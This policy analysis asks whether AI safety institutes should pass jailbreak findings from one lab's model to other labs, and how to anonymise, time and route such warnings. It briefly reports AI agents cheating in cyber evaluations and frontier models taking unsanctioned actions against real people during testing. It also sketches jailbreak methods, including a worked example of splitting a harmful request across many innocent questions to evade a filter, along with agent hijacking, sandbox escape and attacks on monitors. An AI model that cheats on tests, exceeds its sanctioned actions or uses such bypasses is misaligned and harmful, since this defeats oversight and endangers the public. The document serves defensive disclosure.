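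A lab that finds its new model can break into company networks can use the gap to estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a similar model. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers overall capability, while the British figure covers only hacking, so the two don't contradict each other.

### Results without names

UK AISI has also pooled its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute says the report doesn't name models or companies because it is meant to show general trends rather than compare them.

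The section on safeguards shows what other labs can and can't learn from this approach. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It then compared how well the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, held up against requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat Model A, using a weakness that was already public. Model B required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

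Without the names, a competitor can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards over those six months, which would suggest that progress is quick once a lab makes an effort. The results could instead come from two companies that had always differed, which would mean that one leading lab hadn't fixed a publicly known weakness that another had. UK AISI also doesn't identify the publicly known weakness that defeated Model A, although naming it would have let every other lab check for it in an afternoon.

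With the names, other labs would also have known whom to imitate. UK AISI partly makes up for this by naming methods alongside the progress it saw, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a way of training models to be safe, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It therefore credits companies for defences while keeping the weaker systems anonymous. That seems a reasonable compromise if labs would otherwise stop cooperating, but it gives customers little help in choosing between products.

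The anonymity may not be very strong. Many of the charts plot results against each model's release date, and only a few companies release leading models, so a reader who knows the dates could probably guess some of the names. This matters more to a lab deciding whether to cooperate than to one looking for useful warnings, because identifying a competitor's model on a chart doesn't reveal how anyone attacked it.

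Some of the general findings are still useful. AISI found that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology, and that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A lab that had put most of its effort into blocking questions about pathogens would have good reason to test its other safeguards, even without knowing which competitor had made the same mistake.

The delay is too long for urgent problems. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so even the newest results were probably weeks old at publication, and others were much older. An attacker could have used a safeguard bypass many times before a lab read about it in a report like this. Capability forecasts also go out of date, but more slowly. The report put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months, and by September 2026 ministers were giving Parliament a figure of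 five months.

UK AISI planned to publish regular editions, but its list of blog posts showed no second one as of late November 2026. It has updated some of its findings separately. In July it published early lessons from attacking the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. Its summary of the post refers to "frontier AI companies" without naming them. Labs rarely show competitors how they supervise their own agents, so even a general account from an institute that has attacked several of these systems could be valuable.

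### Shared methods and software

An institute that shares a test of its own design lets a second lab check its own model without learning anything about a competitor.

UK AISI made Inspect, its framework for testing language models, freely available in April 2024 and published dozens of ready-made tests for it that November. Inspect's creator said he wanted to give governments, researchers and labs a technical foundation for working together. In October 2025 the institute released ControlArena, which helps researchers run experiments on keeping AI agents under control. In June 2026 it released its Engineering Playbook, along with other parts of the software behind its tests.

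Shared software makes it easier to repeat a published test and to compare two organisations' results. But UK AISI says in the Trends Report that it withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. A lab that installs Inspect can run many of the same kinds of evaluation as the institute, but it would have to write its own questions about, say, producing a pathogen, and would not have the jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models.

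UK AISI has sometimes published both a problem and a way to look for it. On 21 July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Other labs run cyber tests too, so they had reason to doubt their own scores. In the autumn it released Transect, an open tool that helps testers follow what an agent did and choose which parts of the record to investigate. A lab could use it to check old results for cheating without knowing which company's model had cheated most.

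The institute has also published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments where developers run them. Every lab with an agent faces this security problem. If an institute found that one company's agent could escape from a common type of environment, adding the escape route to a public test would let other companies check for it. It would also show the route to anyone who wanted to misuse an agent, so the institute would have to decide whether to wait for a fix before publishing.

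CAISI has also tried agent hijacking on models from more than one company, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and several Chinese models. If CAISI runs new hijacking attacks on the unreleased models it receives from American labs, each lab would benefit from what CAISI's staff had learned from testing the others' models. The published assessments don't show how much it does this.

The institutes also turn what they have learned into general advice. In July 2026 the international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Industry leaders attended the network's meeting in Seoul, where members discussed problems they had encountered when testing AI agents. The network has members in ten places, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, so the guidance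 could reach labs that neither UK AISI nor CAISI works with.

In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) drew on three years of testing to suggest practices for labs. UK AISI argued that progress had outpaced several of the methods labs use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a lab is still developing a model. It hopes the advice will later inform formal standards, but isn't trying to impose requirements.

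Advice of this kind reaches every lab without exposing any of them, but readers can't see the evidence behind each recommendation. A security team that hears that an agent at another lab got past a particular control will probably check that control the same day, but it might leave a general recommendation such as "improve monitoring of internal agents" until next year.

### A competition across many models

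UK AISI has also compared models more directly, using attacks collected from the public. It ran a competition, the Agent Security Challenge, with Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems. It then measured how well models of different ability resisted a selection of the attacks, which covered several types of malicious request.

More capable models were hardly any safer. UK AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

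This finding gives every lab a reason not to assume that its next model will be harder to attack just because it is more intelligent. One company would struggle to establish this alone, because it depends on comparing many models. But the chart doesn't name the models, so a lab can't use it to see whether a particular competitor has found a better defence.

The attacks themselves would be much more useful. Members of the public devised them, so they contain none of the confidential material that a lab gives an institute during a pre-deployment test. If the organisers ran each successful attack on every model and sent each developer the ones that worked on its own, a lab would learn about weaknesses first found in other labs' models without seeing those labs' results. The Trends Report doesn't state whether they did this, or whether the labs received one another's scores. If the organisers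 did share the attacks this way, the competition may have passed more usable findings between labs than all of the institutes' published reports.

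## Should the institutes warn other labs more often?

The institutes should probably warn other labs more often, at least about safeguard bypasses that also work on those labs' models and flaws in shared software, because the labs can act on these at once. Some common objections apply only to warnings that name the tested lab, and warnings seldom need to name it. The most important objection is that labs might start showing the institutes less, and the evidence on that is thin and mixed. The case for sharing findings about capabilities is weaker, because they give other labs nothing to fix.

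### The case for warning

Some developers have argued that labs should tell one another about flaws. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, and the company said it was piloting one with other labs. Google Cloud has argued that if developers keep quiet about flaws they have fixed, similar flaws may persist on other platforms.

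Both companies had in mind warnings from one lab to another. But a lab that warns its competitors has to admit a weakness to them, and it may not know whether their models share it. An institute that tests several labs' models can find out. Shared weaknesses seem to be common. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on a new system for reporting AI flaws, universal flaws often affect several models or providers. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported getting past the safeguards of four major AI platforms (Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, 2026).

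The proposal closest to having the institutes warn other labs is *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends that CAISI and the NSA collect reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack, and try it on models from across the industry. The two bodies would then share information within the government and decide what to make public. The proposal doesn't explicitly include telling every lab whose model failed, though it would be odd to run the tests and withhold the results from those labs.

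Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, propose a system for disclosing jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). All affected labs and the relevant government bodies would hear of a jailbreak at the same time, under an embargo that leaves time for a fix. An independent organisation, not an institute, would notify them.

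Timing may be the best argument for using the institutes, though neither proposal includes it. The organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports about models already in public use, and CNAS's process begins when somebody reports a jailbreak, but UK AISI and CAISI test some models before release. If UK AISI found in March that a jailbreak worked on lab A's unreleased model, it could tell lab B before that lab launched its own model in April. Lab B could then fix its filter before attackers had a chance to use the jailbreak.

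Other routes to lab B are also unreliable. Outside researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's paid programmes for reporting biological and chemical jailbreaks must sign confidentiality agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these agreements leave it unclear whether researchers may tell other companies about a jailbreak that also works on their models. Labs can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an information-sharing agreement. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how this works are public, so outsiders can't judge how often an institute's warning would repeat what the labs already knew.

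Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asks in *Securing AI* whether governments that know of flaws in machine-learning systems have an obligation to disclose them. Staff from the NCSC and UK AISI wrote that programmes inviting the public to report safeguard bypasses could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They were discussing reports to the lab that made the model, not warnings to other labs. But in ordinary software, a finder who knows that a flaw affects several companies' products normally tries to reach all of them.

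### Objections to naming the tested lab

If a warning names lab A, lab B could learn of an unreleased model and launch its own sooner, or it could mention the weakness to a customer choosing between the two companies. No public case shows a lab misusing a warning, but such misuse is plausible because the companies compete for the same customers.

There is better evidence that a named lab suffers bad publicity. After UK AISI published its report on the July 2026 incident, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) covered it with a summary saying that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs like to boast of withstanding outside attacks, which gives them a reason to play down how severe a successful one was. A lab that expected the institute to name it to competitors would have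 a further reason to dispute the institute's findings.

The most damaging example is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model within days of its release. Anthropic described the problem as potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department imposed its ban on foreign users when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, and Anthropic then cut off public access for everyone. The damage came from the government rather than from a competitor using the information, but a lab can't be sure who will act on a flaw once it is linked to the lab's name.

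These objections are much weaker if the institute leaves the name out. If lab B wants to know whether the trick beat a strong safeguard or a weak one, the institute could say so without identifying anyone. Lab B might still guess the source, which is a reason to write and time the message carefully. That risk would justify silence only if lab B couldn't understand the flaw without learning whose it was.

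### Would labs show the institutes less?

Labs take part voluntarily, so even an anonymous warning might make them less open. If a lab concludes that its rivals benefit from its openness, it may share less with the institute, which would then find fewer flaws to warn others about. The institute would also have less to tell the government, and AISI says informing governments is one of the two purposes of its work with labs. The harm from losing one major lab's cooperation could therefore outweigh the benefit of many warnings.

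The aftermath of the July 2026 incident is the closest thing to a test of this objection. UK AISI's public report named Anthropic and OpenAI and was unflattering to both. OpenAI later let the institute test its next models without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic declined to provide Mythos 5.1 in September but published its analysis of the incident alongside UK AISI's in October, so Anthropic and the institute were evidently still in contact.

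Anthropic's refusal fits the prediction that exposed labs will withdraw, but it could easily have had another cause, such as the US government's growing role in testing. OpenAI's continued cooperation fits the opposite view. Both companies were also reacting to a public report that named them, which is much harsher than a private message that doesn't. One case on each side can't settle how labs would respond to such messages.

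Labs' policies give mixed evidence on whether they want findings shared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for sharing information with other companies and governments, because its text relied on phrases such as "may" and "aim to". The confidentiality terms in the reporting programmes also suggest that labs prefer to control who hears about their weaknesses. But Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the government's intervention, so labs may tolerate such sharing without preferring it.

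Technology companies have also accepted the government as a go-between for some AI flaws. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, published a playbook for companies to report and share details of security threats to AI models, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). But under that plan, companies decide what to report. When an institute passes a warning about lab A's model to other labs, it takes that decision away from lab A, and labs are most likely to resent losing that control.

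None of these proposals discusses the fact that each lab would sometimes receive warnings and sometimes be the source of them. A lab that expects to receive about as many useful warnings as its own models generate has little reason to leave. The exchange is worse for a lab with much better safeguards than its rivals, because an attack that beats its defences will probably beat theirs too, while attacks on their weaker defences teach it little. That lab might be the first to restrict the institutes' access to its models, which may be the ones they most need to see. It would be sensible for the institutes to start by sharing a few serious findings and watch how the labs with the strongest safeguards react.

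### Leaks, false alarms and lawsuits

Every additional recipient makes it more likely that the details of an attack will leak, and a working method for extracting weapons instructions cannot be taken back once it leaks. The best evidence about leaks comes from ordinary software. The NSA kept EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft's software, for its own use, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a copy. According to Lawfare, the NSA told Microsoft once it realised this, and Microsoft released a patch before the group published the attack. The case shows that even a secretive agency can lose control of an attack, but it is also evidence against silence, because Microsoft's customers were exposed for as long as the NSA kept the flaw from the company that could fix it.

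The harder an attack is to find, the more secrecy protects against it. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave (their article doesn't say which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Hiding such a method from other labs would do little to stop attackers. Secrecy helps much more with an attack as hard to reproduce as UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

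It also matters whether lab B can use the time that secrecy gives it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, argues that a limited period of secrecy is less useful if AI flaws can't be patched, though the participants couldn't agree on whether or how to change coordinated disclosure. CSET likewise expected slower and imperfect fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The institutes' experience falls between these views. Labs blocked the attacks that testers reported, sometimes very quickly, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

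Lab B would therefore need enough detail to defend against variations as well as the original attack. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that people who disclose machine-learning flaws should try harder to include working exploits. A detailed warning is more useful to lab B but more dangerous if it leaks, so an institute that keeps its warnings vague to limit that danger also loses much of the benefit.

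A warning might also waste lab B's time. An attack that works on lab A's model may fail on lab B's, and a few failed attempts don't prove that lab B is safe, because models can respond differently to the same request. The appendix to *FLARE-AI* points out that AI models lack the clear line between exploited and not exploited that software engineers rely on. If lab B tightens its filter just in case, it will block harmless requests too. According to CNAS, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes stop legitimate users.

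There is good evidence for this objection, since some attacks plainly don't transfer, but it mostly affects how an institute should warn other labs. Trying the attack on lab B's model first, as CNAS's proposal would allow, removes most of the false alarms. If the institute has no access to that model, it could send the warning marked as unconfirmed. Lab B's staff might need an afternoon to check a simple prompt, but a complicated automated attack could take them weeks, so the institute should have a stronger reason to think such an attack will work before sending a warning.

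Lab B could also face legal trouble if it received a warning and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could help an injured person prove negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that disorganisation doesn't fully explain such silence, but one unanswered email isn't enough to tell why xAI didn't respond.

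A letter from a government institute would be harder for lab B to ignore than an email from a stranger, and more damaging in court. This benefits the public because it gives lab B a reason to fix the flaw. Worry about the legal risk is justified only when lab B can't act on the warning, for instance because it is too vague for the lab to reproduce the flaw. Labs might still try to avoid hearing from the institutes. The 2023 workshop report warned that organisations may prefer not to learn about flaws in their AI systems, especially while there are no settled norms for handling them.

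The same report warned that organisations may spend too little on looking for flaws. Warning other labs could make this worse if they came to rely on the institutes, or on rivals that pay for more thorough testing, to find problems. This is only a prediction, and it seems unlikely to matter much. The institutes examine a limited number of models for limited periods, and attackers can start work on the day of release. A lab that waited for warnings would miss most of its own weaknesses, including any unique to its product.

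### When the government has a use for the flaw

Each institute is part of a government that also spies on other countries, and intelligence agencies sometimes want a flaw to stay unfixed. Both governments have a published process for deciding whether to tell a company about a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Officials call the competing interests in these decisions "equities".

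Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (15 November 2017), officials should disclose newly discovered flaws unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them for purposes such as intelligence. Under the same policy, confidentiality agreements with companies may limit what the government can disclose. If CAISI had promised lab A secrecy, it might therefore be unable to warn lab B even if officials decided in favour of disclosure.

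Britain described its own process a year later. GCHQ, which runs it, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, acknowledged that they don't disclose every flaw they find (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018). IPCO, the watchdog for the state's surveillance powers, outlines the process in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel drawn from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, along with a board that brings in other departments as required. A committee under the NCSC's chief executive oversees the work. GCHQ discloses flaws by default and needs a "clear and overriding" national security benefit to withhold one, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

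Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said it could keep a flaw quiet not only for intelligence reasons but also if disclosure would make the product's users less safe, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The second reason could apply to a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the agencies release over 90% of the flaws they find, but that they would have almost no tools for their work if they released them all. The figure doesn't measure how valuable the withheld flaws are.

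Critics object more to who decides than to the principle. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the named decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community, and asked for people from industry and civil society. IPCO now oversees the process and has had a legal basis for doing so since December 2022.

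Neither process clearly covers flaws in AI models. The British one applies to flaws in "technology" that analysts find at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government", which is broad enough to include UK AISI. The American policy covers "information systems and technologies". Like the definitions in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, that wording fits the hijacking of a coding assistant better than a jailbreak. The published descriptions of the two processes don't mention AI models, and there is no public evidence that UK AISI or CAISI sends its findings to these bodies.

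Recent debate has been about the flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than jailbreaks. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that a coming wave of these discoveries requires changes to how the US retains flaws for offensive operations. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse also deals with these flaws, according to Hale (2026) in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*. A jailbreak would need to be reported another way. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had promised too much, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

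The conflict would probably be strongest over agent hijacking. An American or British agency gains little from a secret way past a domestic chatbot's filter if it can ask the lab for a version without one. But a method of hijacking an AI assistant that reads a foreign official's email would be very useful for spying, and it would stop working if the institute warned every lab with a similar product. The agency would then have the most reason to want silence about one of the findings that other labs most need. This is an inference, and no public case shows an agency blocking a warning for this reason.

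The American arrangements make such a case easier to imagine. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Trump administration was debating whether to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in assessing new models. The June executive order gave the NSA a central role. The NSA has long both fixed and exploited flaws, which makes it a capable tester but a questionable judge of whether lab B should hear about one. CNAS would have the NSA help run its proposed jailbreak process but doesn't address this conflict. A lab might also show the government less if it suspected that intelligence agencies could exploit its models' flaws, particularly if it had many customers abroad.

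A disclosure in December 2026 showed how little the public may learn when these agencies handle a discovery. AI companies had told the US government about findings that affect encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies warned of the findings without giving details, and said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that the NCSC's chief technology officer said questions about the secrecy were for the NSA. The agencies may have withheld the details to protect users, and the flaw was in cryptography, not in an AI model. Still, if they handled a jailbreak the same way, other labs would learn that a problem existed but not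 what to fix.

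## How could a warning be passed on without exposing the tested lab?

An institute could protect the tested lab by sending other labs the attack method and a few examples, without any details about the model it first worked on. Recipients might still guess the source from the timing or the list of recipients. The institute would also need a way to send the warning. Leading labs already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, but as of May 2026 that exchange didn't include governments.

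### Asking for consent before the test

Lab A is more likely to let the institute warn other developers if the institute asks before it has found anything. After a finding, lab A knows what it could lose and has little to gain by agreeing. A clause in the access agreement could let the institute tell other developers about attacks its own staff devised, provided it left out lab A's name, results and documents. Lab A might get two working days to point out anything that would identify it. It could ask for changes to the wording but couldn't block the warning. Lab A's consent to the clause would also remove most of the legal doubt about confidentiality.

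In the US, such a clause could go into the new federal testing framework. Under Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, labs give the government early access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Those requirements might already allow some warnings, but outsiders can't check while the framework is unpublished.

Some evidence suggests that labs would accept a clause like this. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws, without knowing which flaws would turn up. But under that agreement each company chooses what it sends, whereas under this clause the institute would choose. In a closer proposal, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs' confidentiality agreements with outside researchers to include exceptions for telling governments, and for telling other labs whose models have the same flaw. An institute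 could ask for the second exception in its own agreements.

The institute could also encourage labs to sign by sending warnings only to labs that have signed. That would leave other labs' customers exposed, so the institute should probably send the most dangerous findings to all labs.

### Choosing which findings to send

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in a few months of 2025. If every lab received every other lab's reports, security teams would soon stop reading them carefully. An institute therefore needs a threshold for which findings to pass on, and two severity scales from 2026 offer a starting point.

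CNAS would judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in a single exchange or throughout a long task, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Anthropic has drafted a similar scale with industry partners, but only for hacking. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could find it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which assessors can then raise but not lower.

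Neither scale measures whether the jailbreak works on other labs' models, which matters most when warning those labs. CNAS proposes that officials test this separately.

Severity also depends on what the attacker could do without the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak that extracts little from lab A's model might also be critical on lab B's stronger one, so an institute that scored only lab A's result could fail to warn lab B.

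Anthropic's scale includes a score for how easily attackers could find a jailbreak, and a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. That makes sense as a measure of present danger, but an institute that used the total score to decide on warnings would rank an attack lower while it was still secret, which is when lab B has the most time to prepare. The institute could ignore how easily attackers could find the method and simply send any finding that would give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack and that probably works on another lab's model.

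### Removing details

In the invented case from earlier, the institute's staff got past lab A's filter by spreading a harmful request over a long series of innocent-looking questions. Suppose the attack succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, and that it worked because the filter reads only the last ten messages.

The institute would have to remove lab A's name and the fact that the model is unreleased. It can also remove the success rate, because lab B can measure its own. The ten-message limit is harder to remove because it explains why the attack works, but the institute can't pass it on if it learned it from lab A's documents. The institute could instead write that a filter is vulnerable if it doesn't read the whole conversation, which a specialist could work out without seeing lab A's design. If the institute left that out too, lab B would learn only that long conversations can weaken safeguards.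 Lab B's engineers almost certainly know this already, and they would have nothing to test.

A warning to lab B can leave out some of the details developers say they need to fix a flaw. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers want to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Sharing those details about lab A's model would identify lab A. Lab B needs them only for its own model, and it can get them by repeating the attack there.

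Examples are more useful to lab B than statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. The institute should write fresh examples, though, because prompts that its staff refined against lab A's filter could reveal that filter's limits. Fresh examples might not work as well, so staff would need to test them first, perhaps on an open-weight model behind their own filter.

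A few examples wouldn't be enough for an attack as complicated as UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, so the institute could share a defence instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to host shared data for training classifiers. Lab B could train its classifier on such data without learning how to carry out the attack, although it would have to trust that the data covered the right cases.

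Even a well-worded warning can expose lab A if the institute sends it only to the other labs. CAISI has agreements with five labs. If it warned four of them and they discussed the warning, they would know that the fifth was the source. CAISI should therefore send the same notice to all five, including lab A. Each of the others could still narrow the source down to four companies, or fewer if it knew who was about to launch a model. The source would be harder to guess if CAISI also sent notices about attacks that its staff found on public products or that outside researchers reported, because a notice would no longer imply a pre-deployment test.

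### Deciding when to send it

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers following the older form of coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity said nothing publicly for a few months but could still tell other affected parties privately. Under that practice, an institute would delay publication while lab A fixed the problem, but it would not necessarily have to delay warning lab B.

Making lab B wait is especially hard to justify when lab A's model is unreleased. Attackers can't reach that model, so the delay protects none of lab A's users, while lab B's customers may already be at risk. If lab A's model has been released, a leak from lab B could endanger lab A's users, so a short delay is reasonable. The delay should have a fixed limit, perhaps 14 days, so that a slow lab can't keep the warning from everyone else. If criminals are already using the attack, the institute shouldn't wait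 at all.

The institute could send routine findings in a monthly batch, which would hide the timing of individual tests and make the source harder to guess. CNAS has suggested monthly meetings at which CAISI, the NSA and model providers would discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and CAISI could pass on routine warnings there. But a month is far too long to delay a warning about a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from a product on sale.

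### Choosing recipients and asking for replies

The institute should write to a named person on each lab's safeguards team and limit what the lab may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and testing a company's own systems (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). An institute could copy this list, which would forbid lab B's sales staff from mentioning a rival's weakness to a customer. But the institute would struggle to prove a subtler breach, such as lab B bringing forward a launch because of what it had guessed.

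A short list of recipients reduces leaks but leaves out smaller developers, some of which would be hard to reach anyway. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of the 264 companies they examined had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Even among large labs, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. An institute would have its own contacts at labs whose models it tests, but elsewhere it might have to use a general inbox, where the warning could go unread.

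The institute should ask each lab to confirm that it received the warning, and later to state whether its model has the weakness and, if so, whether the lab has fixed it. If four labs reply that they couldn't reproduce the attack, the institute probably removed too much detail from the warning and can send better examples.

Neither institute can force a lab to answer, but each could include a duty to reply in its access agreements. A lab worried about lawsuits could give a one-word answer such as "fixed", which would create less of a record than a full technical account but still let the institute decide whether to follow up.

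### An invented warning

This notice applies these choices to the same invented case.

In this invented example, an institute sends a notice to named safeguards contacts at all participating labs without identifying the lab it tested. The institute warns that a filter that reads only part of a conversation can miss a harmful request that a user spreads over many innocent-looking questions. It rates the severity as high for any model that could give expert help with biological weapons, and adds that it has not confirmed the weakness in the recipients' models. Labs can request 20 sample conversations, sent through a secure channel, to run on their current products with all safeguards on. The institute suggests that making the filter assess the conversation as a whole might fix the weakness. Labs may use the notice only to test and improve safeguards, and may not forward it outside their safeguards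 teams. The institute asks them to confirm receipt within two days and to report within 14 days whether their model has the weakness and whether they have fixed it.

The institute holds back the sample prompts until someone at the receiving lab confirms that the notice arrived. If the notice leaks, attackers learn a general idea that many of them already know, but not the working prompts.

| Detail | Treatment | Reason |
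|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Kept | Lab B can't run a check without it |
| General cause | Kept | It points engineers towards a repair |
| Working prompts | Rewritten and sent separately | The originals could reveal the limits of lab A's filter |
| Ten-message limit | Removed | It came from lab A's documents |
| 40 successes in 100 attempts | Removed | It describes lab A's product |
| Lab A's name, model and launch plans | Removed | They are commercial secrets |
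| Date of the test | Removed | It could point to a coming launch |

The timetable might run as follows:

- **Day 0:** Lab A receives the full finding, including the original prompts and results, with a draft of the notice.
- **Day 2:** Lab A's time to point out identifying details runs out.
- **Day 3:** All participating labs, including lab A, receive the notice. The partner institute gets the same text and no more.
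- **Day 5:** Labs confirm receipt, and the institute sends them the samples.
- **Day 17:** Labs report whether they have the weakness and whether they have fixed it.
- **Day 90:** The institute publishes a general description, unless a serious weakness is still open.

If lab A's model were already on sale, the other labs would receive the notice once lab A had fixed the model, or on day 14 if it still hadn't.

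### Channels that could carry it

Both institutes already have contacts at the labs they work with and could send the notice directly. Another channel would be worth using if it reached more labs or hid the source better. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Channel | Status | Who sends and who receives | Could an institute take part? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Running since March 2025 | Six member companies, to one another | Not yet | Members have shared jailbreaks and other flaws |
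| US AI information-sharing centre | Proposed in July 2025, no launch found | Companies and government agencies, to one another | Yes, CAISI would help set it up | None |
| CERT Coordination Center | Running since 1988 | Anyone who finds a flaw, to the companies that can fix it | Probably, at least for software flaws | Long record with software |
| California's reporting office | Law in force since January 2026 | Labs and the public, to the state | Only to report an incident | First public summary due in 2027 |
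| New York's reporting office | Law takes effect in January 2027 | Labs, to the state | No stated role | None yet |
| EU AI Office | Reporting rules in force | Labs, to regulators | No stated role | Unknown |

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the closest match to an onward warning. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete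 safety improvements, but it gave no examples or numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public figures on how much members use the exchange.

An institute can't send a warning through the Forum, but it could ask lab A to do so, and then warn the other labs directly if lab A hadn't acted within, say, a week. Lab A would keep control of the wording, and the companies' existing agreement would cover how recipients use the information. But lab A would have to reveal its weakness to its competitors, unless the Forum removed its name. SpaceXAI isn't a Forum member, so it would miss a warning sent this way even though it has an agreement with CAISI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments, either of which would make it much more useful for passing on warnings.

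The American information-sharing centre would suit CAISI better, if it existed. President Trump's AI Action Plan told the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Similar centres already let companies in industries such as water and finance exchange news of cyberattacks. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the AI centre was still the subject of a "pre-decisional memo", and that an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, knew of no launch date. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do among themselves, which might rule out a second exchange for jailbreaks. CISA's own position has since become less certain. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that the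 agency was missing from public discussion of the administration's new AI task force.

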